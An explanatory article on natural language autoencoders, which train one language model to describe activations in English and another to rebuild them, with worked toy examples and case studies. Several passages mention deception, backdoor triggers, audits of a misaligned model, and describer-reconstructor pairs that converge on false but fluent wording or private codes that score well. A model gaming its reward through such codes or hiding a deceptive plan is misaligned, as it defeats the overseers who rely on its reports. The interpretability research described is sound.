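# Natural-language bottlenecks for interpreting neural network representations

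## Activations, text bottlenecks and what it means for information to survive

A natural-language bottleneck is a step where a procedure must put everything it passes on about a neural network's inner state into ordinary text. Researchers use these bottlenecks to interpret language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. A language model works with long lists of numbers between taking in words and producing them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, compares these numbers to neural activity in a brain. The two are alike at least in that nobody can understand them just by looking.

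*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). One language model, the verbalizer, writes a short English description of a list of numbers. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone.

A few paragraphs of English hold much less information than the several thousand numbers in an activation, and hold it in a different form. The text therefore loses some of what the network computed, and the verbalizer can also add things that the activation never contained. To judge either kind of error, we need to know what the numbers are and what it would mean for a fact to be "in" them.

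### One sentence through a model

A language model given the sentence "The doctor treated the nurse." first splits it into tokens, the units of its vocabulary, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word and the full stop is one token, the sentence has six. The model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token and passes the six vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the vector at "nurse" can include information from "doctor" and "treated". The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, processes each token's vector separately.

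Each part computes an output from the vector it works on and adds it to that vector rather than overwriting it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After ten layers, the residual stream at "nurse" is the starting vector for "nurse" plus the outputs of those ten layers. An activation is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position while the model processes one input.

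Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models studied in *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), has 64 layers, and each activation is a vector of 5,120 numbers. The six tokens about the doctor and the nurse therefore produce 384 activations, or nearly two million numbers. An NLA describes one activation at a time, always from the same layer. The baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, works only on layer 24 of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

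The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. In these models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At "treated", the model has processed a doctor and a verb, and anything the activation holds about a nurse can only be a prediction, so a description that omits the nurse has lost nothing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses this property for testing. Its stories and marketplace scenes fill the slots of a fixed template, so the position of an activation determines in advance which facts it can hold.

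The individual numbers in the vector do not mean much either. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Where researchers have found meaning, it tends to lie in directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem among the units of the multilayer perceptron within a layer. A single unit in their small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They hypothesize that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of them.

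### Codes made of numbers and codes made of text

An autoencoder is a network trained to output a copy of its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a code, its decoder turns the code back into something like the input, and training adjusts both to shrink the difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that if the code were as large as the input, the network could simply copy the input across and would learn nothing. Making the code too small for copying forces the network to find regularities in the input.

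A sparse autoencoder restricts the code differently. The code may be very long, but only a few of its entries may differ from zero at once. Bricken and colleagues write the result as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $x$ is the activation, $b$ a constant vector, each $d_i$ a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ the strength of that direction in this activation. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The vectors they decomposed had 512 numbers, and they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions, with most of the close study going to one of 4,096.

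A sparse code for the doctor sentence might have direction 2,117 at strength 3.4, direction 88 at strength 1.2 and all other directions at zero. To interpret this compact code, a person or another language model has to collect the passages in which direction 2,117 is strongest, find what they have in common and name the direction. This labelling takes a long time, and Šekrst and Geld stress that it can be unreliable, because a label may predict very well when a direction is active and still name only something that tends to accompany what the direction does.

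The NLA needs no labelling, because its code is already English. Its descriptions are restricted in length, however, to fewer than 500 tokens in the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Roughly, if the vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, so 500 tokens can carry at most 8,500 bits. An activation of 5,120 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up about 82,000 bits. Readable English uses only a small fraction of the possible token sequences, so the gap is wider in practice.

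Text has the advantage of grammar. A sentence has a subject and an object and can combine concepts that nobody listed beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder expresses everything as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. But the verbalizer is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it could make its own inferences and describe structure that the activation does not have, while a sparse autoencoder, a much simpler operation, presumably has less room to do so. They also concede that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The text is readable because of how they start the training and because a penalty keeps the verbalizer near its starting style.

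### Concepts and relations

Grammar matters because many facts about a model concern who does what to whom. Dawlah and colleagues compare the statements "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model". Both contain the same concepts: model, user, plan and deceive. Somebody overseeing the model would want to intervene at once in the first case, but the second may just be a user trying a trick.

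The two differ in role binding, the assignment of entities to positions in a relation. Here the positions are the agent, who deceives, and the patient, who is deceived. A readout that lists the active concepts gives the same list for both. Dawlah and colleagues call this a bag of concepts, and argue that most propositions that matter for safety are relational in this way. An English sentence can express the difference through word order, but it can also get the roles the wrong way round.

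### Measuring what comes back

NLA researchers usually score a reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). With $h$ for an activation, $\hat h$ for its reconstruction and $\bar h$ for the mean of all activations in the test set,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the test set. The bottom of the fraction is the error left by guessing $\bar h$ for every activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means no improvement over returning the mean, and a negative score means a worse result than that. The three Claude NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

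Imagine a toy model whose activations have only two numbers. The first is 3 for medicine and −3 for law. The second is 1 if the doctor or the lawyer is the agent, and −1 if the nurse or the judge is. Four sentences then give four activations:

- "The doctor treated the nurse": (3, 1)
- "The nurse treated the doctor": (3, −1)
- "The lawyer sued the judge": (−3, 1)
- "The judge sued the lawyer": (−3, −1)

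Their mean is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 3² + 1² = 10 from it. Suppose the verbalizer names the field and the two people but not who acted. The reconstructor's best output is then (3, 0) for both medical sentences, midway between them, and (−3, 0) for both legal ones. The squared error is 1 each time, so the FVE is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, even though the text has lost all the information about roles. Text that gave the roles but omitted the field would leave an error of 9 and score 0.1.

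Suppose the verbalizer names the field correctly but always reverses the roles. A reconstructor that interprets the text literally is off by 2 in the second number, so the error is 4 and the FVE is 0.6. But if the two train together, the reconstructor can learn to undo the reversal. The FVE then rises to 1, even though every description is still false.

Squared error weighs a direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how much it matters to the model. For example, Dawlah and colleagues, summarising work by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describe the J-space, a part of the activation built from directions that each raise the model's tendency to output one vocabulary word. The J-space accounts for 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but it was decisive when researchers swapped one concept for another inside a running model. An FVE of 0.8 therefore does not show what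 role the missing fifth of the variance played in the model.

### Four questions about a piece of information

Saying that an activation "contains" the fact that the doctor did the treating can mean that the information is present, that a probe can decode it, that the model uses it, or that a text states it. Each meaning needs a different test, and the results can differ.

The weakest claim about information in an activation is that it is present. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost always holds for the input text. With probability one over the model's random starting weights, two different prompts never produce the same final vector at their last token. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. A transformer's operations are very smooth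 (real-analytic), so this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that a random draw has no chance of hitting it. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. A further step shows that ordinary training cannot push the weights into the small set where the distance is zero. Billions of comparisons on six actual models also turned up no two prompts with the same vector.

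The activation at the full stop differs between "The doctor treated the nurse" and its reverse, and in principle it determines every word that came before. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but models store theirs at finite precision, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that coarse rounding can produce collisions. Their recovery algorithm tries vocabulary items one position at a time until the computed vector matches the observed one, and it needs the vectors from all positions. They leave recovery from a single vector, which is all a verbalizer gets, to future work. Even with every position available, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) identifies the difficulty as computing the one right answer efficiently. Very little information is absent in this strict sense, so disputes about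 what an activation "loses" are nearly always about the form the information takes.

Decodability concerns the form in which an activation stores information. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to activations to read off one property. They collect activations from sentences for which they already know that property, find the weighted sum of coordinates that best separates the cases, and test it on held-out sentences. They keep the probe small because, if an activation determines the whole prompt, a probe of unlimited power could reconstruct the prompt and answer any question about it. Its success would then show nothing about how the model stores the answer.

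In the toy model, a probe only has to check whether the second number is positive. But suppose the model instead stored (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the doctor acts, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when the nurse does. No weighted sum separates those pairs, but a probe that multiplies the two numbers can. Dawlah and colleagues ran a multiplying probe alongside their linear one, so that the linear probe's limits alone could not explain a failure to find roles.

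To test whether the model *uses* the information, researchers have to intervene on the activation. In steering, they add a vector to the activation during a run and observe how the output changes. If adding the direction for "the nurse is the agent" makes the model answer that the nurse did the treating, the direction has some effect on the model's answers. In ablation, they set the activation's component along a direction to zero, let the run continue, and check which abilities get worse. Both methods need controls because any sufficiently large change disrupts a network, so Dawlah and colleagues compare their edits with random directions, matched in strength for steering and in number for ablation.

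Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude Haiku 3.5 in which an intervention showed that the model used a piece of information. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the answer became "Sacramento". The swap showed that the answer depended on the Texas feature, whereas a probe alone could have shown only that Texas was decodable.

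The last question, whether a text states the information, concerns the description and its readers. In the toy model, if the next layer only has to choose between medical and legal vocabulary, it needs only the first number. If the verbalizer then writes "a hospital scene with a doctor and a nurse", the text omits the role, even though the role is present in the activation and a probe decodes it perfectly. Ablating the role changes nothing. If the next layer instead had to answer "Who treated someone?", the model would use the role, but the text would still omit it. The verbalizer might also write "the doctor treated the nurse" for both medical sentences, because doctors do most of the treating in the text it learned from. It would be right half the time without having read the role from the activation. The other half of the time, it would be confabulating, giving a detail that neither the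 input nor the activation supports.

Experiments show a gap between what can be decoded from an activation and what a description states. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev, who independently developed a method much like the NLA, found that linear probes classified activations better than the written descriptions did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list three possible causes of a small gain on a classification test: the activation may lack the information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer. More speculatively, they worry that some information is "unverbalizable". For example, a model with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour, may be unable to name the trigger even though other techniques can detect it.

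A verbalizer's description is also distinct from the model's own answer to a question. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses this distinction to test for knowledge that the model can't or won't state when asked. One test uses English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. The reasoning is that a writer's first language helps in predicting the next word, but a chat assistant has probably not learned to remark on it.

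Researchers have taken four main positions on how much of this the text preserves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hold that NLA descriptions, read for recurring themes rather than single details, report information that the model represents. Šekrst and Geld hold that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that its claims about the activation are true. Dawlah and colleagues hold that readings made from vocabulary words show which concepts are present but lose their roles. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* pursue the view that better training of either the describing pair or the model it describes can reduce both the information lost and the details invented.

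## How a natural language autoencoder is built and trained

Nobody can write down the correct description of an activation to use as a training target. Earlier methods relied on questions whose answers researchers already knew from the input, such as what a hidden instruction had told the model to do, which restricts training to facts somebody can look up. For the NLA, according to Anthropic's announcement, an explanation counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

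### From vector to text and back

The method starts with three copies of one language model. The first is the target, the model under study. Its weights stay frozen, and it only processes text and supplies activations. The second becomes the verbalizer, and the third becomes the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer two-thirds of the way through the model for their three Claude NLAs. Depth can matter a good deal. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, an NLA at that depth missed a concept that one just before the midpoint revealed.

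They scale every activation to length 1, keeping only its direction. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so the error is 0 for a perfect match, 2 for vectors at right angles and 4 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same scale with a minus sign, so its reward ranges from −4 to 0, with 0 the best.

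A language model normally looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its prompt. The verbalizer uses a fixed prompt that describes the model as a "meticulous AI researcher", asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, and has one placeholder token between a pair of tags. The program inserts the activation at the placeholder instead of looking up an embedding. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time, sampling each from the probabilities it predicts, so one activation can produce many different descriptions.

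The early layers of an ordinary model never receive a vector from two-thirds of the way up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the strength of the inserted vector matters. In the open models, they multiply it by a constant that makes it much longer than a typical embedding. As a rule of thumb, they suggest the 75th percentile of the unscaled activation lengths at that layer. They guess that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can process it. To choose the constant, they trained verbalizers on correct descriptions and on randomly reassigned ones at several strengths, and kept the strength at which correct descriptions had the biggest advantage over reassigned ones. In informal tests, a learned transformation of the vector before insertion worked slightly better than a constant.

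The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, which requests a summary of the description and ends where the summary would begin. The program takes the activation at the prompt's last token and applies an affine map, multiplying it by a learned matrix and adding a learned vector. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is necessary because the reconstructor's activation and the target lie in different regions of the same space, and the map moves the reconstructor's activation into the target's region. The reconstructor's activation is the state of a model about to summarise a description, whereas the target may come from, for example, the end of a sentence about a doctor.

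### Why the two halves learn differently

Training adjusts both halves to reduce a single quantity, the average squared error of the round trip:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV_\phi(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h-AR_\theta(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation and $z$ is a description. $AV_\phi$ is the verbalizer with weights $\phi$, and $AR_\theta$ is the reconstructor with weights $\theta$. The first average is over activations from a large body of text, and the second is over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each activation.

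The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. With a description and its activation fixed, every operation between the text and the estimate is smooth, so the program can calculate how a small change to each weight in $\theta$ would change the error, then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it.

This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error only through the choice of words. A small change in $\phi$ can't turn "doctor" into a slightly more informative word. It can only raise the chance of writing "doctor" from, say, 40 to 41 percent. The random draw of whole tokens blocks the derivative that regression would need. Reinforcement learning gets around this by working on the probabilities. If the reward is $r(h,z)=-\lVert h-AR_\theta(z)\rVert^2$, a standard identity gives

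$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[r(h,z)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[r(h,z)\,\nabla_\phi\log AV_\phi(z\mid h)\right]$$

The right-hand side can be estimated from samples alone. The verbalizer writes several descriptions, the reconstructor scores each one, and the update makes the high-scoring descriptions more likely. The reconstructor stays fixed within a step.

For their open-model NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). They don't name the algorithm behind the Claude NLAs. GRPO compares each description with the others for the same activation, which matters because some activations are harder to rebuild than others, and an error of 0.3 might be good for one and poor for another. As *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) sets it out, a group of $G$ samples with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ gives each sample the advantage

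$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO assigns every token in a sample that sample's advantage. It also clips the update, which removes the benefit of changing a token's probability too much in a single step.

In each training step of an NLA, the program draws a batch of activations, and the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions for each one. The reconstructor then takes one regression step on those descriptions, and the verbalizer takes one reinforcement-learning step on the same batch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run the two updates in parallel.

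### One activation through the loop

The following numbers are invented for illustration. In the two-number toy model used earlier, the full stop of "The doctor treated the nurse." has the activation (3, 1), where the first number encodes the field and the second who acted. Scaled to length 1, it becomes about (0.95, 0.32). Suppose the verbalizer writes two candidate descriptions:

| Candidate description | Estimate | Squared error | Reward | Advantage |
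|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical story; a doctor has just treated a nurse in Chicago; sentence complete | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.014 | −0.014 | +1 |
| Medical story involving a doctor and a nurse; sentence complete | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.103 | −0.103 | −1 |

The mean reward is −0.059. Each reward lies 0.044 from the mean, which is also the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With only two candidates, this happens however close the scores are. Larger groups give a finer ranking, and the retraining in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses groups of eight.

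The update makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the first description for this activation and less likely to produce the second. All the tokens in a description share one advantage, so the update reinforces "in Chicago" as much as "a doctor has just treated a nurse", even though the sentence doesn't mention Chicago. Over many activations, this accidental reinforcement should average out, unless the false detail starts to help the reconstructor.

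Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from both texts. Its estimate from the vaguer text stays midway between the activations for the two medical sentences, because the verbalizer can produce that text for either. The specific text mostly accompanies only one of them, so the reconstructor's estimate from it can keep improving, and the specific text's lead in reward grows. A reconstruction score can therefore favour informative descriptions even though nobody grades their claims.

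### What keeps the text readable

Reconstruction alone doesn't reward readable text. In early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs collapse into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Unmodified copies of the target model were also a bad starting point. The verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of an embedding.

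The warm start teaches both halves to work with English before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. They then ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last feature must describe the very end of the passage. In their example, a passage about arrests in Korea in 1519 breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude writes in its summary that the dynasty's name needs completing and that an account of the next day's cabinet meeting should follow. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This training alone typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

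Claude is given the passage but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses at what a model might be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt is deliberately leading. A summary can therefore mention things that the activation at the last token doesn't hold, and training a verbalizer to reproduce it encourages guessing. They accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text rather than conversations with an assistant, because ordinary text gives Claude no assistant character to speculate about.

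The style of the summaries persists through later training. The Claude NLAs write short paragraphs with bold topic headings, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts two of the NLAs Anthropic trained on open models, notes that their descriptions tend to have three paragraphs, the last about the token. This order matches the instruction to describe the end of the passage last.

A Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty holds the verbalizer near this starting point. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case the verbalizer's distribution over text from the one it had after the warm start. With the penalty, the verbalizer's training maximises

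$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[-\log\lVert h-AR_\theta(z)\rVert\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(AV_\phi\,\Vert\,AV_{\phi_{\text{init}}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is the reconstruction reward again, with a logarithm in place of the square. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the logarithm because Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, occasionally produces extremely long activations that dominated the errors. Once they scaled every activation to length 1, the logarithm had lost its original purpose. Informal tests without it gave slower training but noticeably better writing at the same FVE.

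The penalty discourages strange text much more than fluent falsehoods. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the pair could improve its score by writing the letters "zq" whenever the doctor is the agent, which is half the time. If the starting verbalizer gave "zq" a one-in-a-million chance at that point in the text, writing it half the time adds about 6.2 to the KL divergence. If the signal is "in Chicago" instead, and the starting verbalizer gave that phrase a one-in-twenty chance, writing it half the time adds only about 0.8.

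Neither the warm start nor the penalty checks whether the text is true. Private conventions in ordinary wording have arisen in small-scale tests. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* used synthetic scenes with known facts, and in all five standard runs the reconstructor ended up depending on false but well-formed wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs, though they expect enough training pressure would eventually produce them.

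The verbalizer could also satisfy the objective in good English by copying out the input, from which a reconstructor could recompute the activation. The length limit on descriptions prevents a complete copy, since the training activations come from longer passages, but some descriptions do quote whole sentences. The penalty does not fully preserve the quality of the writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw decline steadily over training.

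### Reconstruction scores, costs and released models

The Claude NLAs reach final FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8, about double their scores after the warm start. The three target models are Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6, the largest, has the lowest score throughout. However, the three runs differed in length and computing budget, so this is weak evidence that larger models are harder to describe.

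Scaling the activations to length 1 affects what these scores mean, because the error of always guessing the mean activation becomes 1 minus the squared length of the mean. If the mean had length 0.6, for example, that error would be 0.64, and an FVE of 0.7 would leave an average squared error of 0.19. If reconstructions also have length 1, an error of 0.19 corresponds to a reconstruction about 25 degrees from the original.

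The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds a similar amount. If going from step 100 to step 200 added 0.05, gaining another 0.05 would take until about step 400. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, reports a similar range in an independent run. Its NLA, trained on layer 42 of the model's 64, began reinforcement learning at an FVE of 0.53 and levelled off around 0.78 after 800 steps.

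These gains take a lot of computation because reinforcement learning has to update two large language models together. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, to go from 0.38 to 0.71, not including the warm start.

Running a trained NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer generates around 500 tokens for every activation. Describing the six tokens of the doctor sentence at a single layer would take about 3,000 tokens, and describing a 10,000-token transcript would take five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript much longer than that, so in audits they describe selected stretches or random samples of tokens. They also rule out describing every token during large-scale training of a model. Probes and sparse autoencoders might be practical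 at that volume.

Reusing an NLA on related models reduces the amount of training needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually train theirs on an early version of a Claude model and report that it seems to carry over to other versions, though they didn't examine this closely. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this directly and found that NLAs trained for an original model lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of it.

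Alongside the paper, the developers released their training code and NLAs for four open models. The list that kitft, in *NLA Models*, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also gives the number of parameters, or weights, in each half:

| Target model | Layer | Verbalizer parameters | Reconstructor parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 8 billion | 5 billion |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | 12 billion | 8 billion |
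| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | 27 billion | 19 billion |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 71 billion | 47 billion |

The reconstructors are smaller because they stop at the chosen layer. Kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports an FVE of 0.752 for the Qwen pair on its own training data, and Featherless' *Llama 3.3 70B NLA L53 av* reports 0.80 for the Llama pair on its own. Scores on unfamiliar text could be lower. About 95 percent of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. By contrast, half of the activations used in reinforcement learning for the open models came from conversations.

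## The case that the text reports what the model represents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue for their method by noting that the reconstructor has only the description to work from. If its output is close to the original activation, the text must have carried much of what distinguishes that activation from others. Because the length limit rules out copying a long passage, they think describing what the model is doing with the passage may earn more reward than quoting it.

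The researchers see a further advantage in not asking the verbalizer a question. If a researcher asks a describing model whether the target represents the user as Russian, the question suggests an answer, and the describing model may guess "yes" without reading anything from the activation. An NLA's prompt is the same for every activation, so it offers no such cue. The verbalizer also receives one activation rather than the whole conversation, which the researchers speculate makes it less able to add its own conclusions.

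The training rewards only reconstruction, and the paper calls it "surprisingly effective". Its evidence that the text means what it appears to mean comes from case studies and tests with known answers.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody can list everything an activation contains, but in some settings researchers can predict part of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five such settings and had a grader check whether the descriptions recovered the expected information. They ran these tests at successive points in training the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Among other things, the descriptions recovered user traits that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. If a user asks how to stay awake on night shifts on a ward, "nurse" is a likely inference even if the word never appears.

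Scores rose with the FVE for all three models, though some of the gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose only from 83 to 86 percent. This NLA did best on four of the five tests, although its FVE was the lowest of the three throughout. The researchers point out that the target models differ too much for a fair comparison, but the result is still a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by FVE alone.

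The tests do not establish how much an NLA adds. An ordinary language model that could read the full input would probably score highly on all five, so the researchers use them only to compare NLAs with one another. The verbalizer could also infer "nurse" from an activation that held only "ward" and "night shift".

Another experiment tested whether NLA training teaches a general skill at reading activations. The researchers fine-tuned versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four points in its training to answer questions about activations, such as what language a text is in. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 that had received only the question-answering training. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the version from right after the warm start sometimes beat the later ones. Training a model to reproduce up to 50 tokens that came before an activation takes less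 compute and often worked about as well as preparation. Much of the skill therefore seems to come from any practice at turning activations into text, rather than specifically from the reconstruction reward.

There is better evidence that the two halves communicate in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered finished descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the effect did not grow during training. These changes would have broken a private code that depended on exact wording or order. Rewriting the description to remove contradictions and compressing it to two or three sentences each lowered the FVE substantially. The researchers attribute both drops to the information that these rewrites remove.

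The descriptions also agreed strongly with the features of sparse autoencoders, although they often make more specific claims than a feature can confirm. For example, a feature for historical records supports the claim that a text is about Korean history but can't confirm the name of a particular king.

### How many checkable claims are true

Many claims in a description concern the input text, so a reader can check them against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary prose and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims and judge them. Claims about themes were correct more often than claims about details. For one passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), claims about general topics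 were right about 64 percent of the time, and claims about specific quotes or numbers 24 percent.

The developers therefore advise people to read NLA descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several token positions. When they generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred were more often true. These descriptions aren't independent evidence, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and the same verbalizer reads all of them, so a mistake can also recur. Anthropic says its researchers also try to corroborate a finding by other methods before fully trusting it.

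The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative. To test whether the reconstruction depends on the claims being true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. The error grew more when they deleted a true claim than a false one. Among false claims, it grew more when the deleted claim was related to the passage. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

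Šekrst and Geld explain the same ordering without appealing to truth. A false claim about the right dynasty moves the reconstruction close to the right place, unlike a false claim about an unrelated subject, and true claims do best because they are usually the closest. Šekrst and Geld also stress that, as the developers acknowledge, the test covered only claims about the input text. It included no claims about what the model was thinking, the kind most of the case studies depend on.

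### The planned rhyme

The first case study uses a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line, about the man's hunger, ends with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before it writes the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same thing in Opus 4.6, and the verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The description also contained inventions, such as the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt.

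To test whether the rabbit mattered, they edited the description by hand. "Rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers steered with the difference between them:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}})-AR(z_{\text{original}}),\qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

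Here $h$ is the activation at the line break, the only position they changed. Taking the difference cancels any reconstruction errors that the two versions share. The fraction keeps only the direction of $\Delta$, and $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to $h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as $h$. If the two are at right angles, their sum points about 27 degrees away from $h$.

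At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A more direct test, replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, did not change the behaviour of Opus 4.6. The same test consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. For Opus 4.6, the researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, that it may be spread across several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not preserve it well enough.

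They take the result as evidence that the description is causally related to what the model writes. They also acknowledge that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit had an effect but conclude only that the word picks out a state, since changing it led the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. Only the model's output after steering bears on whether that state acts as a plan.

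The output supports part of the planning interpretation, because a change at the line break altered a word near the end of the next line. Later tokens can evidently use what the model stores at the break. But adding "mouse" there doesn't prove that the model was already relying on "rabbit", since a strong addition could have overridden a choice the model would otherwise have made later. The independent work on Haiku 3.5 makes the planning interpretation more likely than this experiment could on its own.

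### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the message mentioned vodka and the reply came in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have triggered the switch, because the descriptions already referred to Russian at earlier tokens, before the model could have processed the word. The model also still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

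They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, respectively. In each one, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not adding foreign languages at random.

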